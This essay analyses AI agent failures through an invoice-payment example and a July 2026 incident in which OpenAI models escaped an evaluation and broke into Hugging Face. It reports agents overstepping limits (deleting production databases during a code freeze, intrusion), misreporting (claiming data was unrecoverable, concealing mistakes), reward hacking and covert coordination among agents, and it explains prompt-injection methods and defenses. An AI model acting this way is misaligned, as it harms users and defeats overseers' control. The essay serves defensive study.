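Fine-tuning can damage a model before anyone uses it, but a sound model can also go wrong because of something it reads while working. The risk is greatest for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to read files, send email, run code or pay bills.

Suppose Maya runs a small design studio and tells her AI assistant to "pay the printer's $1,800 invoice". She means a print shop she has just started using, whose account number appears only on its invoice. An attacker could divert the money by hiding an instruction in the invoice to pay a different account. The assistant could also send the money to the wrong account by accident, even if the invoice is genuine. It might take "printer" to mean the company that leases Maya her office printer, and pay that company because it is on her list of saved suppliers.

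The hidden line is a prompt injection, an instruction that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent will act against its user's wishes. It can work because the model receives Maya's request and the text of the invoice as one stream. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) writes that nobody has a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and only process the rest. Many developers therefore add filters that look for suspicious text. Willison objects that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks still fails, because an attacker will look for the other 1 percent.

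Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AutoDojo*. One filter, PIGuard, stopped every standard attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but 28 percent of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt to the defense. PIGuard also removed harmless text that agents needed for their work. No such filter could prevent Maya's accident, because a genuine invoice contains nothing suspicious.

### A plan that documents cannot change

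In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. One plans the task and uses the tools but never reads documents, while the other reads documents but has no tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a weakness in this design, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A hidden instruction could still make the reading model return the wrong account number, and the payment would go there. Their own system, CaMeL, adds labels that record where each piece of data came from. It would handle Maya's request like this:

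1. A planning model sees her request and a description of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, gets the account number and pays $1,800 to that account.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the account number, a second model reads the invoice and returns it. This model can't use any tools.
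4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy that someone wrote in advance, and allows or refuses the action.

The guarantee, as stated in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), is that untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes but can't add a new one. If the hidden line tells the assistant to email Maya's client list to a stranger, nothing happens, because the plan has no step that sends email.

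Changing the account number requires no new step, so the labels have to deal with it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, which extends CaMeL, give this rule for payments:

$$\text{always}\,\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

"Tainted" means that the value came at least partly from an untrusted source, so the system may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted. Maya gave the amount herself, but the account number came from the invoice, so the payment can't go through automatically. The policy could refuse it or ask Maya to approve it. The interpreter doesn't check whether the account number is right, so it would also stop a payment to the real print shop.

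The guarantee covers only a single agent. Suppose a bookkeeping agent reads the invoice and then writes to a payment agent, "Pay $1,800 to this account." The payment agent treats that sentence as its user's request, so it trusts the tainted number. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. When asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, the agents also emailed it to an outside address that someone had planted in the database. The researchers' remedy is to pass untrusted values between agents separately from instructions. In their wider tests, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL, and none with the remedy.

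### Tasks solved and attacks stopped

Researchers usually measure such defenses with *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated settings such as an office, a travel service and a bank. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, solved 59, but at least 20 attacks got past it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an agent without it.

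Part of the disagreement may come from the policies, which can make the same system strict or lenient. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with its policy checks off and then on. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, whose planner can approve the use of particular untrusted data before anyone opens a document. The results below are for GPT-5.2 and exclude attacked runs of CaMeL that did not finish.

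| System | Ordinary runs solved | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |

In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the fixed plan blocked the attack because the attack needed a step that the plan would never contain. Turning on the policy checks stopped the remaining attacks, but CaMeL then failed almost half of the tasks it had solved without them. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks.

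Both attacks that got past Randori involved a task in which the user asks the agent to pay an invoice in a file, which the attacker has replaced. Labeling data by its source can't help because the forged invoice comes from the same place as a genuine one. The agent can refuse to take account numbers from invoices, which makes the task impossible, or accept them and risk paying a forged invoice. Debenedetti and colleagues had placed this kind of attack outside CaMeL's threat model, and Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of all defenses that track data.

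Ma and colleagues compared ten defenses on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the models. Without a defense, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the user let a document determine the actions, as in "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the two more specific kinds of request. Maya could therefore protect herself by naming the print shop and typing in its account number from a source she trusts. This would also prevent the misreading, so it is a cause-independent defense, though it leaves the assistant with less to do.

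The researchers who ran these comparisons all had rival defenses, so they had some interest in making CaMeL look impractical. But Peters-Gill's team, which includes one of CaMeL's developers, also found that a multi-agent version of CaMeL made agents less useful, though the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models. Some newer models also resist simple attacks without an added defense. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 percent of the time. A company can therefore have practical reasons not to use CaMeL, even if its engineers know the security research well.

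### A wrong plan with the right labels

In the accidental version, the planning model writes a program that looks up "printer" among Maya's saved suppliers, finds the leasing company and pays it $1,800. The amount came from Maya and the account number from her own list, so neither is tainted, and CaMeL's policy allows the payment without asking her. If the model had interpreted her request correctly, it would have taken the account number from the invoice, and the policy would have stopped the correct payment.

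CaMeL still guarantees that outsiders can't change the plan, but not that the plan is what the user meant. The AgentDojo figures don't show how often such accidents happen. The benchmark scores each ordinary task only as solved or unsolved, so a harmless refusal counts the same as a payment to the wrong company.

CaMeLoT goes further because it checks the whole plan before any of it runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. If the planner forgets the approval step, CaMeLoT finds the faulty path and sends it back for repair. This catches honest oversights, although its developers built it to extend a defense against attackers. But someone has to think of the rule first. CaMeLoT can also use a language model to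 derive rules from the user's request, but a model that has already misread "printer" may misread it again when deriving the rules.

An agent can resolve an ambiguous request by asking which printer Maya means, but *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that asking can make attacks more likely to succeed. It tested ten models on 728 combinations of task and attack, comparing ordinary attacks, planted in material the agent reads, with attacks that arrived with the answer to the agent's question. When the attack came with the answer, its success rate rose from 1.8 to 34.0 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 2.2 to 35.7 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A filter adapted to the problem lowered Gemini's rate only to 27.0 percent.

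Asking is still sensible if only Maya can answer, but it becomes risky if outsiders' text can get into the reply, for instance if she pastes in part of an email. CaMeL would offer little protection if its planner treated that reply as part of her request. Asking questions to prevent accidents can therefore make attacks easier, and people who teach models to ask good questions would not notice unless they also tested for attacks. Sehwag and colleagues say nobody had studied this risk before.

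### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted the live database that his application depended on. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that this happened during a code freeze, after he had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself, and The Stack quoted a description of Replit's rollback function that already covered database changes.

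Fixing the plan in advance and labeling untrusted data defend against outsiders, and no outsider was involved in Lemkin's case. An enforced rule against deleting production data would have worked, but Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, which a language model can fail to follow. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the database, the command fails regardless of how the model interprets its instructions.

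Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to Fortune, he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking live code. NDTV reported that Replit was also working on staging environments, where developers can test changes before they go live, and that Masad promised an investigation and a refund.

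The separation and the backups would help just as much if a hidden instruction had caused the agent to delete the database. Software engineers had used both to guard against human error long before 2025, so it is hard to blame their absence on a gap between safety and security research. Convenience is a likelier reason, because an agent with access to everything is easier to set up.

In a similar accident in April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) describe the case in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the security company Cyera. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but after a problem with its credentials it sent a destructive command to the live system. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old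 copy stored elsewhere, so some recent data was permanently lost.

In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups had saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware wrote in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* that an agent with access to a production server had reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season.

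The PocketOS case shows that a separate test environment and a backup are not enough if the agent can act outside the test environment and delete the backup. At least one recent copy of the data has to be kept where the agent can't access it, under different credentials. Companies that fear extortion by hackers need the same arrangement, because an intruder who can delete the data will try to delete the backups too.

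### Permissions, delays and approvals

Security engineers call the general principle least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. In *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, Sancho (2026), a researcher at the security company TrendAI, argues that companies should apply it to agents. The article responds to incidents, including the July 2026 intrusion examined in the next section, in which Sancho believes no AI system had malicious intent. Sancho is thus recommending a security method for failures that did not begin with a hostile person.

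Suppose Maya's studio has $60,000 in the bank, and she limits the assistant to $2,000 per payment and $4,000 per day. The bank enforces the limits, so they hold whether the assistant follows a hidden instruction or misreads her. Like the robot safety filters, they restrict actions regardless of the reason for them. The most she can lose in a day falls from $60,000 to $4,000, though the limits would still allow the mistaken payment of $1,800.

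A one-day delay during which she can cancel a payment would cut her expected loss from accidents by 90 percent if she noticed nine out of ten wrong payments in time. An attacker may wait until she is on vacation, so in the worst case she would still lose $4,000 a day. A mistaken payment is also easier to recover, because the leasing company will probably return the money and a thief won't.

Other permissions help with only one version. If the assistant may pay only saved suppliers, it can't pay a stranger's account, but it can still pay the leasing company. Maya also has to add the print shop to the list before she can pay its genuine invoice. Still, restrictions of this kind can have little effect on usefulness. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points, and no more than 11 percent of attacks succeeded on any of the three kinds of request.

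| Defense | Hidden instruction in the invoice | Misread request |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for suspicious text | Stops some attacks | No effect |
| CaMeL's fixed plan | Stops added steps, but not a changed account number | No effect |
| CaMeL's labels and payment rule | Stops the payment or asks Maya | No effect if the wrong payee is a saved supplier |
| Payments to saved suppliers only | Stops payments to strangers | No effect if the wrong payee is a saved supplier |
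| Limits on amounts | Caps the loss | Caps the loss |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | Works if Maya notices in time | Works if Maya notices in time |
| Approval of each payment | Works if Maya checks the payee | Works if Maya checks the payee |

Approval can stop both the attack and the accident before any money moves, which makes it look like the best protection, but it depends on Maya's attention. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the danger of user fatigue, which Willison describes as people starting to say yes to everything when they get constant requests. If Maya approves 40 routine steps a day without reading them, she will also approve the wrong payment, whether an attack or an accident caused it.

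CaMeL can reduce the number of questions by asking only about tainted data, but then it never asks about the misread request. It would be better to decide when to ask based on the consequences, for instance before any payment over $1,000 or any irreversible action. The question also has to include something Maya can check. She would notice the misreading at once if asked "Pay $1,800 to the leasing company?", but not if she saw only an account number. To expose the attack, the assistant should show the account holder's name from the bank's records, since an attacker could have altered the name on the invoice.

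There is little direct evidence on how much it helps to make agents ask for approval before they act. Halamish and Tokarev counted 65 incidents in which an agent deleted something important, and reported that most involved coding agents that did not have to ask first. They can't tell how many deletions asking would have prevented. In Kumar and colleagues' registry of agent incidents, real harm occurred in 8 percent of the records on agents that need approval and 54 percent of those on fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to approval. Most records in the approval group describe vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone, and only two describe attacks or accidents in real use.

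Two cryptocurrency incidents resemble the two versions of Maya's payment. Halamish and Tokarev describe a case in which a user asked the coding agent Claude Code to close one trading position. The agent also moved about 1,446 USDT, a token worth roughly one dollar, from one of the user's wallets to another without permission. In the other case, fraudulent prompts allegedly led a trading agent to transfer 55.5 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network, out of a wallet. A limit on transfers would have reduced the damage in both cases.

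### Causes in incident records

The second cryptocurrency case appears in *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The article divides incidents into accidents and deliberate attacks. Engineers need to know how often each occurs to decide which defenses are worth building, but most public databases were not designed to record the distinction.

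The OECD's incident monitor has a page on the Replit case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). The page classifies the harm, the industry and the people affected, but shows no category for accident or attack. An AI-generated explanation on the page attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse", although nobody had used the agent to do harm. The explanation also mentions permanent data loss, although Lemkin had recovered the data. A researcher who counted attacks by searching for "misuse" would wrongly include this accident.

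Kumar and colleagues compared four general databases and found that only the AI Incident Database had fields for how an agent came to fail, and those were optional. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases rely on public reports or voluntary submissions, which seldom contain enough detail to establish a cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI safety incidents as still at an early stage and warns that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

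Kumar and colleagues' registry does record whether an adversary was involved. It contains 487 events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026:

| Type of event | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

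Attacks and accidents account for almost equal numbers of reported harmful events. Halamish and Tokarev sorted about 7,200 reports with a language model, followed by a manual review. They found 344 cases of damage by agents, 188 of them without an outside attacker. Neither count gives the true rates, because victims may keep quiet, reporters prefer dramatic stories, and nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells products that protect company data. But both counts show that attacks and accidents do real damage, which is enough to justify testing for both.

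Tests have concentrated on attacks. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark involve an attacker. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* makes a similar complaint about two guides that security teams use. All seven failure types that Microsoft added in 2026 to its list for agents assume an attacker. The security organization OWASP includes the Replit deletion in its guide, but Cyera argues that the guide treats such cases as exceptions. This is some of the clearest evidence in the eight cases that the division affects what people prepare for, since the same agents, with the same permissions, fail both by accident and under attack.

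The OECD article nevertheless argues for keeping records of accidents and attacks partly separate. After an attack, investigators need to know how easily someone could repeat it, how many products share the weakness and who already knows about it. If few people know, publishing the details could help other attackers before the developer has fixed the system. Accident reports seldom need such secrecy, and a form full of questions about attackers could obscure important facts about an injury or a rights violation. The article therefore suggests either adding fields for security incidents or creating a parallel process for them, with a clear way to move a case from safety to security when the cause is uncertain.

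Maya's payment shows why that last provision matters. Her accountant sees only that $1,800 went to the wrong account and will probably record a mistake. If someone later finds the hidden line in the invoice, the case has to go to people who can warn the print shop's other customers. To find that line, investigators need a log of what the assistant read and where the account number came from. CaMeL's interpreter already tracks the source of each value to stop attackers. If the company kept those records, an investigator could see whether the number came from the invoice or from Maya's list of suppliers, and would then know which kind of failure to look for.

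## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: a security breach or misalignment

People can agree on what an AI system did and still disagree about what kind of failure it was. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to do this, so the intrusion was an accident if judged by its cause. To Hugging Face, it looked like an attack. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI announced its involvement, refers throughout to an attacker, and the company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. An AI-generated note in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) combines the two views, attributing a cyberattack to a malfunction.

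Lin and colleagues' definitions separate safety from security by intent, but they don't settle how to classify the intrusion because they leave open whose intent counts. The models wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and one passage describes the activity as "arguably unauthorized" before returning to the goal of finding a solution. If such reasoning counts as intent, the intrusion was an attack with an AI system as the adversary. If only people's intentions count, it was an accident in which the models used an attacker's methods. The classification matters in practice because OpenAI had different habits for security breaches and misalignment.

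### Two months of warning signs

OpenAI intended most of the agents in these experiments to work separately, and many to work without internet access. In May 2026, some began leaving notes for one another on a shared server that supplied software packages. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
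|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Let the work continue |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, another alarm led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of the server | Opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked credentials |
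| July 7 | No new alarm | Resumed the evaluations |
| July 19–20 | A third alarm led to the discovery that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face | Began stopping evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

The responders on July 5 did what security engineers normally do after a break-in. They blocked the known routes, replaced what the intruder had touched and told the software's maker about the flaw. That can be enough when the intruder is an outsider who has to start again. Here the trouble came from OpenAI's own evaluation, which the company restarted two days later. By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed between July 10 and 13.

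Rebuilding the server had erased the old message board as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. Yet the internal team had seen some of this communication about six weeks earlier, and the June 27 responders had also identified the board. Hugging Face made the break-in public on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own models.

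### From "security issue" to misalignment

OpenAI's first public statement, on July 21, was labeled "Security" and described a "security incident during model evaluation". By late August, the company was describing the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue" because the models had compromised a platform, but had since concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

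In the meantime, staff had reviewed large amounts of the models' written reasoning. The evaluation contained 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they had read about the test online and inferred that the grader would also check their method. They kept going for days to satisfy this check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not make. This is reward hacking, which doesn't require the broad change of character seen in emergent misalignment.

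A second episode from the same months shows the difference the label made. OpenAI's agents had taken over pages of a German-language coding wiki, where they made more than 15,000 edits and, according to Fortune (2026), shared tips on cheating in evaluations. SiliconANGLE reports that someone on OpenAI's network was browsing the site on June 21 and that the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI said nothing publicly until September, after outside researchers had documented the activity.

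Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* contains OpenAI's full explanation. The company had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications, such as the documents that accompany a new model. It considered the wiki episode similar to cases it had already described. It followed a traditional security playbook for the Hugging Face intrusion and disclosed it publicly the day after finding the connection.

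In the same summer, OpenAI disclosed an episode it called a security incident within a day and kept quiet for weeks about one it called misalignment. The comparison is imperfect because the intrusion was much more serious and its victim had already announced it, which left OpenAI little room to wait. According to Engadget, Reuters reported that OpenAI kept the wiki episode quiet while it was facing criticism over the breach. That criticism would have given it a motive unrelated to any research tradition. OpenAI also did not say when it had learned of the wiki episode. Still, OpenAI itself gives the classification as the reason, and companies seldom volunteer an explanation that makes their procedures look outdated.

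OpenAI then changed those procedures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the new rules, which let any employee flag a suspected case of misalignment for the safety and alignment teams. The company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Employees who want a case published can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. The first six cases included models that concealed mistakes, invented data or uploaded files to public sites without asking, and a security team might not have investigated some of them. However, complex cases that involve other organizations go through a slower process. The wiki episode would probably have been one of these, so outsiders may still wait longest to learn about the cases that matter most to them.

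Later in September OpenAI announced that it was notifying dozens of third parties. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists some conduct familiar to security teams, such as the use of exposed credentials, alongside what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's sites and leave the owners to clean it up. The company also found 53 instances in which its agents had put users' images on image-hosting sites, leaking private data that no attacker had sought.

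### Remedies under three headings

OpenAI grouped its response under security and monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The last two columns below give each measure's likely effect, first if a model misbehaves without anyone telling it to, then if a person attacks the company or manipulates its agents.

| Measure | OpenAI's heading | A misbehaving model | A human attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
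| Stronger isolation of test machines and networks | Security and monitoring | Limits what it can reach | Limits how far an intruder can move |
| Continuous simulated attacks on that isolation | Security and monitoring | Finds gaps before the model does | Finds gaps before the intruder does |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Security and monitoring | Can expose a plan before it succeeds | Helps if the attacker works through a monitored model |
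| Rewards for stopping when a task is broken or impossible | Alignment | Removes a reason to cheat | Little effect |
| Training to distrust unauthorized instructions | Alignment | Makes it harder for agents to draw one another in | May also help against prompt injection |
| Rules on who must respond and who may approve a restart | Incident response | Gets a dangerous run stopped | Gets a compromised run stopped |

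Isolation, which comes entirely from security engineering, defends against a breach whatever its cause, as do the limits on agents' permissions that security specialists recommend. The rewards for stopping come entirely from alignment research and would do nothing against a human intruder.

Monitoring joins the two fields more closely. A second system reads a model's reasoning for signs of misalignment, and an alarm now goes to security engineers as well as researchers. For the most severe alarms, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's blog post groups monitoring with security, while its technical report makes it a separate pillar, which is a small sign of how poorly monitoring fits the old categories.

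The training against unauthorized instructions is also relevant to both accidents and attacks. During the intrusion, one agent wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted permission to proceed with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. An agent that accepts orders from a stranger's note is also vulnerable to prompt injection, so a model that learned to check who may authorize an action would be harder for both other agents and attackers to mislead. OpenAI presents this training only as alignment work. Only tests against attackers who adapt to the training could show whether it also works against them.

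According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate deserves some caution, because staff had used hindsight from the incident to improve their monitoring of these same behaviors. People at OpenAI also did receive an alarm on June 27, investigated it, found that it was real and let the evaluation continue. The 30-minute rule would have required them to pause the run if someone had rated the alarm as severe enough, so that rule may matter more than the better monitors.

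OpenAI also tested how much its usual safeguards would have helped, since it had turned some of them off during the evaluation to measure the models' maximum capabilities. With ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the same tasks could fall more than a hundredfold. As a hypothetical example, a behavior that appears in 2 of 100 runs would appear in 2 of 10,000. A company that makes 50,000 runs would still see ten cases, and when agents share what they find, one success can spread to the others.

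### Guardrails that refused the defenders

The intrusion also exposed a failure in safeguards that were working as designed. Hugging Face's staff first tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

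The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent no stolen credentials outside the company's computers. At the time, nobody at Hugging Face knew which model the intruder was using. OpenAI had switched off its models' cyber safeguards for a test, so the models that broke in had worked under fewer restrictions than the ones available to the people responding to the intrusion.

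A guardrail of this kind judges the text of a request. An attack log contains the same commands whether a thief or an investigator submits it, so better reading of the text can't separate them. Suppose a share p of the people who submit such text are attackers. Let H be the harm done by helping an attacker, and B the benefit of helping a defender. A provider that sees only the text does better to refuse whenever

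$$p\,H > (1-p)\,B$$

With invented values of 5 percent for p, 100 for H and 1 for B, the left side is 5 and the right side is 0.95, so the provider refuses, although 19 of every 20 people asking are honest. If identity checks reduce the share of attackers to 1 in 1,000, the left side falls to 0.1, the right side rises to 0.999, and the provider should help. Helping would also be justified without an identity check if B rose to 20, as it might during an active break-in, but the guardrail can't detect a break-in from the text.

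The reply to Hugging Face's complaint was that vetted security workers could already use models with fewer restrictions through trusted-access programs. Such programs are a sensible way to lower p. But in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, contends that no leading provider offers legitimate incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. The two claims may be compatible, since a program that vets people in advance does little for a company that has not enrolled when an intrusion begins over a weekend. Consistent with this, Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a capable model before they need one.

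Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Willison (2026) drew a wider conclusion, calling the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that within days, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source tools for defense. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort by companies that want to keep governments from restricting open models. Those models have the opposite problem, because people can sometimes remove their guardrails, and a version that helps any investigator will also help attackers.

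According to Platformer, one reason the investigation was blocked is that the US government had required companies to limit their models' cyber capabilities before release. The problem may therefore not be solely that safety teams failed to think about defenders, since a company under such a requirement has a strong incentive to refuse doubtful requests. Refusal is usually a safe fallback for a chatbot, but it can delay a defender and give an intruder more time.

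### An alignment failure, weak security or bad management

Commentators drew three main lessons from the intrusion. One, shared by many people in AI safety, was that it was above all an alignment failure. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a textbook example of an AI that pursues success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards "will not be enough" as models improve, and that developers have to fix a training process they do not know how to fix. The events of early July support this. After engineers patched the server, the agents found another way out almost at once, because the models were still trying to do the same thing.

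Fried and Sabin report that many security specialists saw neglect of basic precautions and thought ordinary controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Ortutay (2026) records the same criticism in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. The analyst firm Forrester wants companies to control evaluations as rigorously as products in public use. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove some safeguards to measure its models' full abilities, but argues that the company should then have relied more on other controls.

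In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar (2026) object to the way both sides talk about the models and treat the intrusion as a management failure. They count 64 days from the warning signs of May 26 to July 29, when OpenAI found a last copy of the models still running. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the first message board. In their view, people set the goals, loosened the rules and chose to resume the tests, so an investigation that starts with the model's behavior helps the company build its defense. They also object to the word "rogue" because it suggests an escape that nobody could have foreseen.

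The way companies described the event gives this some support. Lawfare points out that an account of astonishingly powerful models can also serve as a product demonstration, although it does not suggest that OpenAI staged anything. But Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI tried to restrict them on July 5 and 6, and the restrictions failed within days. The company could have left the evaluation off, which is a kind of control, but that does not show that anyone could have run it safely with the methods in use. An explanation based on management's decisions must also account for why these models, and not earlier ones, turned a badly supervised test into a break-in.

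Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will spread and cause problems much as other technologies have. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they agree with security specialists that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that the intrusion is primarily a security story, but they also agree with the AI safety community that technical and policy measures are urgently needed. They want the next dollar to go to AI control, meaning methods that keep an agent from doing harm whatever goals it learned in training, because they expect more from it than from further alignment research. They write that known methods would have prevented this intrusion, but that nobody has solved the problem for more capable agents. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

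Control in this sense resembles the safety filters on robots, so it is a natural topic for the two communities to work on together. Like those filters, it can miss routes to harm that nobody foresaw, and these models had just found several. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

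Much of the disagreement is about timing. It is reasonable to think that ordinary security would have stopped the July 2026 intrusion, and also to doubt that it will stop a much stronger model. The factual dispute is whether containment can improve as quickly as models' capabilities, which the incidents of one summer can't settle.

The two camps also overlap more than their slogans suggest. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes communities that clash over how to keep AI under control and who decides whether it is safe. Yet Recorded Future, a security company, also calls the incident a failure of AI safety. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher quoted by Scientific American, considers the testing "totally normal" but expects people to see the event as a turning point for AI safety. Mowshowitz's later post, *More On An Internal OpenAI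 Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, lists failures of supervision, procedure and infrastructure as well as misalignment. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the causes were "a combination" of insufficient controls and models that had advanced faster than the company expected.

### Did the classification delay the response?

The case for blaming the classification begins with the late-May warning. OpenAI has said that it used to treat misalignment as a research question, and research findings don't normally prompt an urgent response. If the internal team saw an interesting quirk of training while the July responders saw a compromised server, each had only part of the explanation. Someone with both parts would have known that the intruder would return as soon as the evaluation resumed. The improvised board, which looked harmless as a research observation, was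 also how agents passed credentials and discoveries to one another.

The June 27 alarm is harder to explain this way. It came from a cybersecurity tool, so nobody had to recognize a research finding as a security problem. Responders traced it to the right evaluation, recognized the message board and still advised against stopping. What they learned did not reach the leaders of another security response eight days later. That was poor communication within security, and it could have happened at a company that did no alignment work.

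Correctly identifying the problem and agreeing that it was serious did not by themselves lead to a quick shutdown. OpenAI knew on July 20 that its models were responsible. By Nguyen and colleagues' account, it shut down the research models on July 23, stopped training and inference on July 25 and found the last active copy on July 29. Some of that time may have gone into preserving evidence or locating copies across a large computing system.

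Pressure to continue is also plausible, though the evidence is indirect. An interview in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) describes a conflict between the careful responses these problems need and the "breakneck speed" at which companies want to move. OpenAI says its later pause in training brought significant costs and delays, which suggests what a responder would have had to weigh in June. Nguyen and colleagues add that the company fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. None of this shows that anyone kept the evaluation running to meet a deadline.

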